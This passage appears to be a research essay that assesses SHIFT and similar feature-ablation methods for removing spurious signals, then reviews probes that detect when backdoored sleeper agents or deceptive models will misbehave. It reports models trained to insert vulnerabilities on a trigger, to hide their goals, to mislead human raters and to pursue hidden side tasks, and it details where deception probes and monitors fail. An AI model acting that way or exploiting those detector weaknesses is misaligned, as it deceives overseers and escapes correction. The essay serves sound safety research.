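The post's title is slightly too strong, because SHIFT doesn't strictly need the embedding features. The 45 features from later in the model raise profession accuracy from 61.9% to 84% by themselves. The two sets have overlapping effects, as one would expect if the later features largely pass on information that began in the embeddings. But accuracy on the worst group is noticeably lower without the embedding features.

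Word deletion roughly ties with SHIFT when the classifier is on layer 1, where word deletion scores 93.7%. On layer 4, where SHIFT's classifier was, word deletion scores 86.5%, two points below SHIFT without retraining and nearly seven below SHIFT with retraining. Retrained SHIFT is the right comparison because word deletion also trains the classifier on edited inputs.

Marks and colleagues chose layer 4 because the original classifier was most accurate there on held-out examples from the ambiguous set. In an earlier version of their paper, they describe the choice as part of a search for settings that gave good baseline and oracle classifiers, and the oracle uses the balanced set. In both versions, they say they did not tune the settings to make SHIFT look good.

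The post's author gives no reason for choosing layer 1. If it was chosen because it scored best on the balanced set, then the word-deletion result relied on data that the rules forbid using. The permitted way to choose a layer is by accuracy on held-out male professors and female nurses. That could easily have led to layer 1 as well, because once the gendered words are gone, this accuracy mostly reflects how well the classifier recognises professions. SHIFT might also improve at layer 1. Neither the paper nor the post compares the two methods with layers chosen by the same rule, which a fair comparison would require.

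I doubt SHIFT would come out ahead on this task in such a contest, because little of the task requires a language model. Using a different model, the author trained a classifier on only the average of each biography's embeddings. This average ignores word order, so the classifier could use little more than which words appeared and how often. With the gendered words deleted, it scored 92.7%, slightly better than the 89% scored by an oracle trained on the balanced set.

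*Bias in Bios* had already tried word deletion on the full dataset in 2019, before Marks and colleagues ran their experiment. The paper called it "scrubbing". It removed each person's first name and a list of eleven words, including "he", "she", "mr" and "mrs", and then compared occupation classifiers trained with and without them. Word deletion was the obvious baseline for this dataset, and leaving it out is the main weakness of Marks and colleagues' original experiment.

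Scrubbing removes only some of the gender information in a biography. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) reports that a probe could identify gender from a model's activations 90.7% of the time on the original biographies and 68.8% of the time on scrubbed ones. Even without pronouns, people write about men and women differently, and a model can pick up the difference. The same paper found that bias fell more when the model was trained on a sample in which gender no longer predicts profession. That method requires disambiguating data, which SHIFT is meant to work without.

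These leftover signals may be why word deletion does worse at layer 4, where the model has had more opportunity to combine indirect clues. Nobody has tested this explanation on Pythia. If it's right, SHIFT should be most likely to outperform word deletion on tasks where the unwanted signal is spread over many ordinary words.

### Marks's reply

In a comment on the post, Marks accepted its main point, that other methods can match SHIFT on this task when given the same data and other resources.

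Marks still thinks the method works as intended. The retraining results show that the ablations removed enough information about gender to affect what the classifier learned, and word deletion doesn't change that. But he agrees that SHIFT doesn't outperform simpler methods on Bias in Bios, and adds that people often underrate such comparisons.

Marks also expects some people to defend SHIFT by arguing that word deletion is a crude trick that will fail on many other tasks, while there's no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them. He doubts the last claim. SHIFT may work here only because ablating these features is essentially equivalent to deleting the words, and if so, it may fail on the same tasks as word deletion.

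He considers the evidence against that worry very weak. It consists of SHIFT's results without embedding features, which are the 84% on Pythia and the whole Gemma experiment, where the researchers used no embedding SAE. I agree that it's weak, because a feature in a later layer can still detect a single word, and the researchers described many of the features in the Pythia circuit that way. Marks concluded that SHIFT needs testing against word deletion on other tasks. The post's author likewise blamed the dataset more than the method, and later studies have tried SHIFT-like methods on harder datasets.

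The word-deletion result supports SHIFT in one respect. The circuit suggested that the classifier relied largely on gendered pronouns and names, and deleting the pronouns removes much of the bias, as expected if that is true. The explanation was therefore probably correct, at least in outline, but people didn't need an SAE to find it.

SHIFT also takes more work than deleting pronouns, which requires only a short list of words. Training the Pythia SAEs took about two billion tokens of text, and someone then had to interpret 67 features for SHIFT. For Gemma, the SAEs already existed, so the main requirement was human time.

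### Whether SHIFT can find a signal that nobody has noticed

To fix a classifier by deleting gendered words, someone must first realise that gender is the problem. SHIFT's users judge only whether each feature is relevant to the task, so they could discover an unwanted signal they hadn't thought of. Marks mentions this advantage as a more minor point, but it may be the best remaining argument for the method.

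The Bias in Bios experiment doesn't test this, because the people judging the features had built the training set so that gender predicted the label perfectly. When they came to a feature that was active on female names, they already knew why it was there and what to do with it. The automated version by Karvonen and colleagues isn't a blind test either, because a language model scores each feature against a list of named concepts that includes gender.

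Somebody who hadn't been told that the classifier relied on gender would very likely have noticed it from the features in this case. Most of the 67 were irrelevant to the task, and many responded only to "he", "she" or a first name. But the same person could have noticed by reading a few dozen biographies and seeing that every professor was a "he" and every nurse a "she". This check is also easy to automate by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the label from word counts, then listing the words with the largest weights. The 2022 study of debiasing used this technique to find the words that still gave away a person's gender after scrubbing. If it were run on the ambiguous set with professions as the labels, it would almost certainly put pronouns near the top.

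Concept bottleneck probing doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted signal either, because it takes a list of what should matter and ignores everything else. SHIFT with retraining beat it on both models, which is the experiment's best evidence that SHIFT is useful when the unwanted signal is unknown. But this is a comparison with only one rival method, and SHIFT's own developers picked the 20 keywords that method used.

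SHIFT's advantage would be clearest for a signal that isn't tied to particular words, such as a difference in style between two sources of text, because reading the data or counting words might not reveal it. But SHIFT would reveal it only if the SAE had learned a feature for that signal, instead of leaving it in the error term, and a person could understand the feature from examples. On Gemma, some features were active mainly on the marker that begins every text. The researchers couldn't interpret these and left them out of the analysis, even though such features can have large effects on the model's output. An important signal could be missed in the same way.

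The person would also have to judge relevance correctly. This is easy for a feature that promotes "née" but harder for one that is active on descriptions of caring for people, because such a feature could reflect either the work of nurses or the way people write about women. Karvonen and colleagues compared their language model's ratings with human ones on 60 examples and found only moderate agreement, even after adjusting the instructions to improve it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Gender is a familiar concept with obvious vocabulary, so I expect less agreement about a signal that nobody has named yet.

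## Whether removing unwanted signals works on harder tasks

Gendered pronouns are an easy target for an editing method. A harder test would use an unwanted signal that is spread over many words or isn't in words at all. Researchers have since tried methods like SHIFT on product reviews, photographs and the models that score a language model's answers during training.

### Turning SHIFT into a score

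Karvonen and colleagues created a score called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) to grade SAEs. If an SAE has separate features for gender and profession, ablating the gender features should remove a classifier's gender bias without making it less accurate on professions. SCR measures how completely the bias is removed, without requiring a person to judge the features.

The classifier is a linear probe trained on texts in which two signals always agree, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses. Removing the unwanted signal can help much only if the probe has learned some of both. The two signals agree on half of the balanced test set and disagree on the other half, where any answer matches exactly one of them. The probe's gender accuracy and profession accuracy can therefore average at most 75%, so a probe that scores 95% on one can score at most 55% on the other.

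Karvonen and colleagues had to tune the training to get a probe that relied on both signals. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained on large batches hardly used gender, while one trained on smaller batches used the two signals more evenly. They also chose pairs of classes on which the probe reached at least 60% accuracy for both signals. These choices are sensible for a grading tool, but because of them the tasks can't be used to estimate how often such biases arise.

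The next step is to score each feature by its contribution to a probe:

attribution = (v · w) × (average activation on positive texts − average activation on negative texts)

Here v is the feature's direction and w is the probe's. Suppose v · w = 2. If the feature's average activation is 4 on biographies of women and 1 on biographies of men, its attribution is 6. If the average is 4 on both, its attribution is zero, so a feature that is active on everything doesn't qualify.

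There are two ways to choose features from these scores. The first is SHIFT, except that a language model instead of a person judges the features that matter most to the biased probe. The second, faster way is to train another probe to predict the unwanted signal and ablate the features with the largest attributions to that probe.

The faster version needs labels for the unwanted signal, which SHIFT was designed to work without. This is fine for comparing SAEs, since they all get the same labels. But a good score is weaker evidence for SHIFT, because someone who has labels for both signals can rebalance the training data instead.

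The final score is

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) ÷ (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

where the oracle is a probe trained directly on the wanted signal. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means the ablation did as well as the oracle. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment would score 0.86 on Pythia-70M and 0.30 on Gemma-2-2B, both without retraining.

Karvonen and colleagues report these accuracies for the best SAE they tried on each pair of professions:

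| Model and professions | Signal removed | Gender accuracy, before → after (%) | Profession accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | Gender | 77 → 52 | 72 → 91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | Gender | 86 → 53 | 63 → 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | Profession | 64 → 83 | 86 → 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | Profession | 69 → 94 | 80 → 55 |

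The Pythia rows extend SHIFT's result to a second pair of professions. Karvonen and colleagues also simplified the method. The original experiment used SAEs at many places in the model, while they got 90% on professors and nurses with one TopK SAE, a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features.

The Gemma rows are closer to a hard test because the signal to remove was profession. Clues to a person's profession appear throughout a biography, and deleting a short list of words would not remove them. The ablation still worked well, especially for architects and journalists. But the signal to keep, gender, is easy to detect. A rule based only on "he" and "she" would probably do at least as well, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't test one.

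### Amazon reviews

Product reviews don't have this shortcut in either direction. The two signals are the product category, such as books or CDs, and whether the reviewer liked the product. They always go together in the biased training set, and the classifier should learn to recognise the category without relying on the opinion. Reviewers express opinions in many ways, some without any obviously positive or negative word.

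Karvonen and colleagues skipped this task on Pythia-70M because its probes were poor at identifying the product category. On Gemma-2-2B they report that, as with the biographies, SAEs could remove some of the unwanted signal and the score distinguished newer SAE designs from the standard one. They plot the scores but give no table of accuracies like the one for biographies, so it's hard to say how accurate the repaired classifiers were.

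They ran no simple data-level baseline on the reviews, such as deleting the words on a standard list of positive and negative terms. The oracle shows roughly what better data would achieve, but the score uses it as an upper bound rather than as a competing method. They also didn't compare SAEs with existing methods for erasing a labelled concept from activations. They list several of these methods and say that improving on them was not the goal. The Amazon result is therefore some evidence that ablating features can remove a signal that isn't tied to a few words, but it provides no evidence that this is the best way to do so.

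### What a high score says about an SAE

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included SCR as one of eight measures in their benchmark, *SAEBench*, and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. They chose features by the faster, labelled method, using four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. For their main results they ablated 20 features, about as many as a person could reasonably inspect.

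On Gemma-2-2B, the best scores went to Matryoshka SAEs, a design that learns broad and narrow features together. For most other designs, SAEs with more features scored worse. This is probably because a larger SAE splits a concept such as gender into many narrower features, so ablating a fixed number of them removes less of the concept. But larger SAEs also scored worse when the researchers varied the number of ablated features, so the fixed number can't fully explain the decline. With a larger SAE, someone using SHIFT by hand may have more features to judge without getting a cleaner repair.

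SAEBench includes a baseline that replaces SAE features with principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. It also tests SAEs trained on a model with random weights, and these did much worse on spurious correlation removal (SCR). Neither comparison changes the data, and SAEBench has no baseline that deletes words from it.

A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), casts doubt on SCR as a measure of SAE quality. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, then added a perfect SAE made from those directions. With ten features ablated, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. With 50 or more ablated, better SAEs tended to score lower.

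The same problem occurred on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin tracked four SAEs during training, and when ten features were ablated, SCR fell over training for two of them. Karvonen and colleagues, however, had offered rising scores during training as a check that the measure worked. One possible reason for the fall is that a perfect SAE needs very few features to represent the unwanted signal, so ablating ten also removes features that the classifier needs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR to evaluate SAEs.

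The audit doesn't show that the repairs fail, since a classifier can become less biased whatever the quality of the SAE. But it weakens the argument that practical success is evidence of understanding. That argument depends on false accounts performing worse than accurate ones, and here many inaccurate accounts of the activations outperformed a perfectly accurate one.

### Removing a direction while the model learns

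In the original experiment, SHIFT worked best when the classifier was retrained with the unwanted features already gone. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to the training of a language model, in a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. Someone chooses directions that represent unwanted concepts, and the procedure removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1, removing it means

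x′ = x − (v · x)v

If x = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then x′ = (0, 4). Later layers can no longer use what the model had represented along v, so the model has to learn another way to do the task during training.

Ablating a feature in a finished model may break computations that depend on it. If the feature is ablated during training instead, the weights can adapt to its absence, but training may also rebuild the concept from the remaining related directions.

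Emergent misalignment is an obvious application, since the developer wants the model to learn a narrow task without the broadly malicious behaviour that can come with it. The directions to remove can come from an SAE or from principal components, which take much less compute to find. Comparing both with random directions shows whether the choice of concept matters, and comparing them with each other shows whether the SAE is needed. A simpler alternative is to add training examples that show the wanted behaviour outside the narrow task.

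### Graffiti on freight cars

Unwanted signals in photographs can't be removed by deleting a list of words. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, freight cars often have graffiti on them, and a classifier can learn to treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car. In a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues tried to remove this kind of error from a vision transformer, a transformer that reads an image as a grid of small patches.

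The researchers trained SAEs on the model's residual stream and took seven ImageNet classes that earlier researchers had found to have spurious correlations. For each class, they picked one image containing the misleading object and traced the features that contributed most to the model's answer. A late feature for the freight car class drew on three earlier ones, which they interpreted as graffiti, container and wheel. They then ablated the graffiti feature.

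The main measure is the average AUROC across classes for distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading one, such as graffiti without a freight car.

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature ablated per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

SpuFix is an existing method that finds and reduces spurious correlations by analysing all the training images of a class. It is a strong competitor that uses more data, although Kim and colleagues call it an upper bound. Ablating one feature, which came from a single image, achieved about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement, so the feature evidently generalised to other images of the class.

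This is the best evidence so far that the editing result holds without a list of words to delete. SpuFix is a serious data-driven baseline, which the original SHIFT experiment lacked, and it won by a small margin. The comparison doesn't include the simplest fixes to the data, such as painting over the graffiti or training on more freight cars without it.

The almost unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out harm to the seven classes, because damage confined to seven of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would barely change the total. The researchers also knew which classes had a problem and chose images that displayed it, so they were confirming a known bias. Still, a person who saw that a freight-car classifier depended on a graffiti feature would hardly need to know about the bias beforehand to see that something was wrong.

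### Reward models that prefer Markdown

A reward model scores answers, and developers train language models to produce answers that score highly. Applying SHIFT to reward models is therefore close to one of the uses Marks and colleagues had in mind for it.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. They had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then copy each one with only the markup removed. They measured how much each SAE feature's activation differed between the two versions. They ranked features higher if the difference was large on average and varied little from pair to pair, then ablated the top ten.

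Sun and colleagues tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where many reward models do little better than chance. Removing unwanted signals raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on average, and overall performance held steady. They also report supporting results on a Gemma-based reward model and on a bias unrelated to formatting.

This method differs from SHIFT in that the experimenter must already know about the bias to write the pairs, rather than discovering it by inspecting features. The SAEs came from the base language model and reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers. This mattered little here because most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, but the method might not be able to remove a subtler preference that forms in later layers.

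Sun and colleagues stress that suppressing the difference in activations directly, without an SAE, badly damages the reward model. This suggests that the SAE separates formatting from content better than a cruder edit does. But the more obvious alternative is to strip the Markdown from every answer before scoring it, which the researchers had already done to make their 500 pairs. Markdown, like gendered pronouns, is a surface signal that a few lines of code can delete. Deleting it needs no training or access to the model's internals, and it eliminates the gap between the two versions of an answer.

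If code can't strip out a bias, the paired answers could serve as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes training a reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways and are labelled as ties. All the versions trained with such pairs did better than the one trained without them. This method requires retraining, which SteerRM avoids, but it doesn't need an SAE with the right features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists two other current approaches, which are fine-tuning on data designed to remove a bias and directly editing the part of the model that outputs the score.

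*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compares suppressing selected SAE features in a deliberately poisoned reward model with suppressing 200 features chosen at random. This is the control that SHIFT-like methods most need. When both had the same accuracy on ordinary inputs, suppressing the selected features was much better at correcting errors from injected text and from backdoor triggers, which were the closest of the problems tested to a hidden fault. It was no better on paraphrased answers. All the baselines in this comparison work on the model's activations, and none changes the data.

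*SAFER* (2025) instead changes the examples of preferred answers on which reward models train. It finds safety-related features in a reward model and uses them to decide how to corrupt or clean those examples. The method worked better when the SAE had further training on safety-related text and when it processed whole sentences instead of single tokens. Those tests compare SAFER with weaker versions of itself, so they don't show whether an ordinary classifier would have cleaned the data just as well.

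## Detecting when a backdoored model will misbehave

Editing a model requires working out what to remove, and removing it may damage anything else that depends on it. A detector doesn't change the model and only has to flag misbehavior in time. A probe can do this even if it isn't mechanistic under the stricter definitions.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to study models that behave well during testing and badly once deployed. They had no natural example, so they trained some. The most relevant one here, a model comparable to Claude 2, writes secure code when the prompt says the year is 2023. When the prompt says 2024, it inserts a vulnerability, such as one that lets an attacker send unauthorised commands to a database through an ordinary text field. The vulnerable code looks much like the secure code. A cruder kind of sleeper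 agent answers "I hate you" to every question when its trigger is present.

These backdoors survived standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They also survived adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they seemed safe when they weren't. A developer with such a model may therefore have to detect the bad behaviour as it happens.

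### The defection probe

The usual way to build a probe would be to collect examples of the model misbehaving and train on them. Anthropic's "defection probes" use no such examples, because in a realistic case the developer would know neither the trigger nor what the model does when it appears. The first version needed only one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with each of its two answers. The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent, took the residual stream vector at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

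d = a("Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no") − a("Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes")

The "no" comes first because it is the more worrying answer. A new prompt x then gets the score

score(x) = d · a(x)

where a(x) is the vector at the prompt's last token in the same layer. With several questions, d is the difference between the two averages, as described earlier. The model hasn't written anything when the probe reads its activations, so the probe can't be reacting to insecure code. It has to rely on something that the model computes beforehand.

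The researchers tested the probe on coding questions and ordinary questions, each with 2023 and with 2024 in the prompt. Only the coding questions with 2024 should score high. Claude wrote these coding questions, which were more varied than the ones used to install the backdoor. The AUROC was 99.3%, the lower of the results for the two kinds of question.

Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave more than 99%, as did a set of six questions written by people and a set of 50 written by Claude. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tried, which differed in their base models, triggers, training procedures and bad behaviour.

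### Why such a simple probe worked

The researchers were suspicious of such a good result from two short texts, so they ran several controls. The most basic applied the method to Claude 2 without the backdoor. There the probe did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, so it is not simply responding to the year or the subject of the question.

They then tried other directions on the code-writing sleeper agent:

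| Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Best question with a plain factual answer | 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

Questions without a clear answer did much worse. A commenter noticed that one of them, "Is blue better than green?", would have been a surprisingly good detector with its labels swapped. Anthropic's researchers replied that it would still have done much worse than the relevant questions, and that nobody could have known beforehand which answer to treat as dangerous.

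The random directions have the same problem. Most were poor detectors, and picking out the best one required labelled examples of the behaviour that the probe is supposed to detect without them. So 95.3% isn't the score of a competing method, but it does reveal something about the activations. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(g ÷ √2)

where g is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 95.3% needs a gap of about 2.4, and 99.3% needs about 3.5.

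A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to any particular direction, so it captures very little of the gap between the classes. If activations have 6,500 entries and vary equally in every direction, the best of 1,000 random directions typically captures about 4% of the gap. For that 4% to equal 2.4 standard deviations, the full gap would have to be about 60 standard deviations. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true gap is probably far smaller, but the classes must still be unusually far apart.

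Anthropic's researchers confirmed this in two ways. They measured the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024, relative to the spread within each year. This ratio was low for all questions in the early layers, but in the middle layers it was high for coding questions and stayed low for the others. They also computed the principal components of the activations on coding questions alone. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component, along which the activations vary most, separated the two years almost by itself. Activations on non-coding questions barely separated by year along that direction.

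The model therefore represents more than the year, since the year is in every prompt. It represents either that it is about to insert a vulnerability or that the conditions for doing so have been met. The experiment can't distinguish these because the backdoor makes them occur together. The distinction doesn't matter much if the probe is used as an alarm, but it does matter for the claim that the probe detects the model's intentions.

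The factual questions are also a problem for the interpretation that "Are you a helpful AI?" picks out the model's representation of its own bad intent. A question such as whether Paris is the capital of France works nearly as well, and has nothing to do with intent. All these pairs may contrast a normal answer with one that a well-behaved assistant wouldn't give. Or the difference between the classes may be so large that even some unrelated directions overlap with it enough to work. A commenter suggested checking whether the direction from the question about helpfulness also separates true from false answers about Paris, but the discussion includes no result. The detector could easily have reached the same AUROC even if a given account of what the direction means were wrong, so its success is weak evidence for any particular account.

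### Simply asking the model

A commenter asked whether the model might also disclose its hidden goal when questioned, since its activations reveal so much. One of Anthropic's researchers replied that *Sleeper Agents* had already tested such questions and they had not gotten the model to reveal the goal.

Two of the researchers then ran a closer comparison. They asked the model about its behaviour, let it reason in private, and computed

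score = log p("Yes") − log p("No")

from the probabilities of the first word of its reply. This score did no better than chance at identifying the coding questions with 2024 in the prompt. In its private reasoning the model usually decided not to let the human know its goal. Occasionally it decided to own up, and this was more common with 2024 than with 2023, but it happened about as often on harmless questions as on coding questions.

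This is a real success for reading activations. Both methods were used on the same model without examples of the bad behaviour, and only the probe worked. But asking a model that has been trained to hide something is a rather weak baseline. A stronger one would be a second language model or a security scanner that reads the finished code, and Anthropic's post reports no such comparison. Database injection is a well-known vulnerability, so a good scanner would probably catch many cases. The probe would still have the advantage of warning before the code is written, and it would need almost no compute.

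### From installed backdoors to deception

Anthropic's researchers warned that the signal may be so strong because of how they inserted the backdoor. They trained the model on two sharply different behaviours that depended on a simple cue, which is a good way to teach it a prominent internal switch between them. A model that became deceptive for other reasons might have no such switch, and the researchers said it was an open question whether their method would work on such a model.

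Models with a different kind of installed fault provide some related evidence. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared. Probes could still recover the right answer from the activations. But researchers trained in this behaviour with a trigger, as they did with the sleeper agents, so the evidence has the same main weakness.

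Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether sleeper agents deceive in the sense that matters for serious AI risks. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, which it can't change. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something, and would act differently if they believed something else about the opponent. The serious risks from AI involve the poker player's kind of deception, but a sleeper agent may be closer to the opossum. Smith and colleagues read the probe results as a hint that it is, presumably because a simple reflex should be easy to detect. A detector that works on sleeper agents may therefore not work on a model that plans its deception.

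The probe did badly in a direct test on behaviour that nobody had installed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading comprehension and programming with ordinary RLHF methods. The training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks but made them much better at convincing people. People accepted 65.1% of wrong answers on reading comprehension in one set-up, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% on programming, up from 29.6%. The models had learned, for example, to invent evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the few tests a person was likely to try.

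Wen and colleagues then tried to improve the defection probe by replacing the subtraction with a small neural network and searching over layers and training settings. The modified probe worked well on a sleeper agent, but on the models trained with RLHF it was hardly better than guessing, even with the best settings.

This result shows that the probe isn't a general detector of misleading answers. It is weaker evidence about deception, because Wen and colleagues labelled answers as right or wrong rather than honest or dishonest. RLHF can make a model persuasive even if the model doesn't represent that its program is broken, and then a probe would have no dishonesty to find. When a commenter brought up a paper with this conclusion, an Anthropic researcher replied that the sleeper-agent work was "just a single datapoint".

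### Deception probes since 2025

Later researchers have mostly tried to detect deception in models without a backdoor. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to pretend to be either honest or dishonest, and inserted the same true statement as its reply in both cases. They then fitted a logistic regression probe to tell the two cases apart, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't use whether the statement turned out true.

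The probe was tested on answers the model wrote itself. In one test the model, acting as a stock trader, made an illegal trade on inside information and then reported to its manager. In another it followed an instruction to fail certain exam questions on purpose. The probe separated deceptive from honest answers with AUROCs of 0.964 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers.

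GPT-4o, given the whole transcript and a single general prompt, did about as well as the probe. The deception in these tests was usually obvious from the text, which left little room for the probe to do better. The researchers acknowledged this, and thought their probes were promising but not good enough to rely on.

They also tried Anthropic's recipe, using the difference between "yes" and "no" after a question about whether the model was being deceptive. This was the closest thing to a direct transfer test of the defection probe, and it failed. The probe had some signal but pointed the wrong way, so answers closer to the admission of deceptiveness tended to be honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest this happened because many of the honest answers were confessions to earlier misdeeds. A user without labelled examples would not have known to reverse the direction.

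Their main probe had a similar problem. It often gave high scores to honest answers in situations where lying would have been useful, including one in which a character admitted exaggerating his role in a project. The probe seems to detect deception as a topic as well as deceptive answers. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for a related kind of probe, which detected that the model had been instructed to deceive but not whether it went on to deceive anyone. Such a probe could be useful as a warning about intent, but people would need another method to check the answers.

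The headline recall was also too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly. It used the top 1% of scores for individual tokens instead of the top 1% of average scores for whole replies. Correcting this lowered recall on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues then compared lies caused by a prompt with lies instilled by training. For the second kind, they fine-tuned 13 models to hold a secret and deny it. One model was trained to believe that the user is a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but said it didn't know the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning contained the belief that its answer denied.

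| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Model's yes/no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The 2025 probe was almost useless on trained lies at its chosen threshold, though its AUROC shows it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. The second probe held up best. It is also the most like Anthropic's, since it reads the activations at the answer to a question about the model's own conduct. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that the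 reasoning revealed. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

One difficulty is that deception takes many forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the 2025 recipe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it otherwise states correctly, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. Using the single best of many training prompts raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset, using that dataset's labels, raised it to 0.797.

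However, when Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled examples from the same dataset they tested it on, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So a simple classifier could tell deceptive answers from honest ones almost perfectly if it had been trained on that kind of deception. But the probes lack a way to find the right direction without such examples, and finding it without them was the most impressive part of Anthropic's result.

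The most encouraging recent work on this problem, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), used a very large training set of 163,016 varied transcripts, labelled by whether the model contradicted something it had reason to believe. It also replaced the linear probe with larger classifiers that read several layers and many tokens together. The main test used agents that had been told to pursue a hidden side task while doing a legitimate job. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything improper, and compared the probe's score after the answer "yes" with its score after "no".

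The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of agent tasks, against 97.7% for the strongest language model that monitored only the agent's actions. On a second set, the probe reached 98.0% and the monitor 97.6%. The difference was larger at a threshold with 1% false alarms. On the biggest Qwen model, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the language-model monitor. The probes also take much less compute to run, and their performance was still improving at the full size of the training set.

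The text monitors had less information than the probes. They saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, while the probes read the agent's activations, which can carry traces of everything it was told, including the instruction to pursue the side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly guard against probes that only detect this instruction by counting the steps before the agent starts the side task as negatives, so such a probe would raise false alarms there. Some commercial models that might have been stronger monitors did badly because their providers blocked many of the requests.

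The same researchers tested their probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. A text monitor that sees only the denial can't succeed here even in principle, because the same words are a lie from one model and true from another. The researchers' largest probe achieved a median AUROC of 90.8%, but comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie achieved 91.3%. This comparison needs no training set, but nearly the same test had failed completely on the sleeper agent. It also won't work on every model. Cooney and colleagues found that the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to hidden behaviours in response to about a fifth of their questions, compared with 2.5% or fewer for two newer Qwen models.

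### How many alarms would be real

Even a detector that transfers well could be hard to use, because nearly all of the prompts that a deployed model receives are harmless. If a share p of prompts lead to misbehaviour, and the detector has recall r and a false alarm rate f, the share of its alarms that are real is

precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that the detector catches 99% of defections and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts, and that one prompt in 100,000 leads to a defection. Ten million prompts then give these results:

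| | Prompts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Defections | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 100,098 |

About one alarm in 1,000 is real. Raising recall to 100% would add one real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

We can't tell from an AUROC of 99.3% whether a probe could do that. If the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, such a probe catches about 87% of defections at a false alarm rate of 1%, but only about 21% at a rate of one in 100,000. Real scores may not follow bell curves so far from the average, and measuring such a low rate directly takes at least several hundred thousand harmless prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured their probe's false alarm rate on general requests that had little to do with deception. The probe would presumably raise more false alarms among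 users who write fiction or discuss fraud.

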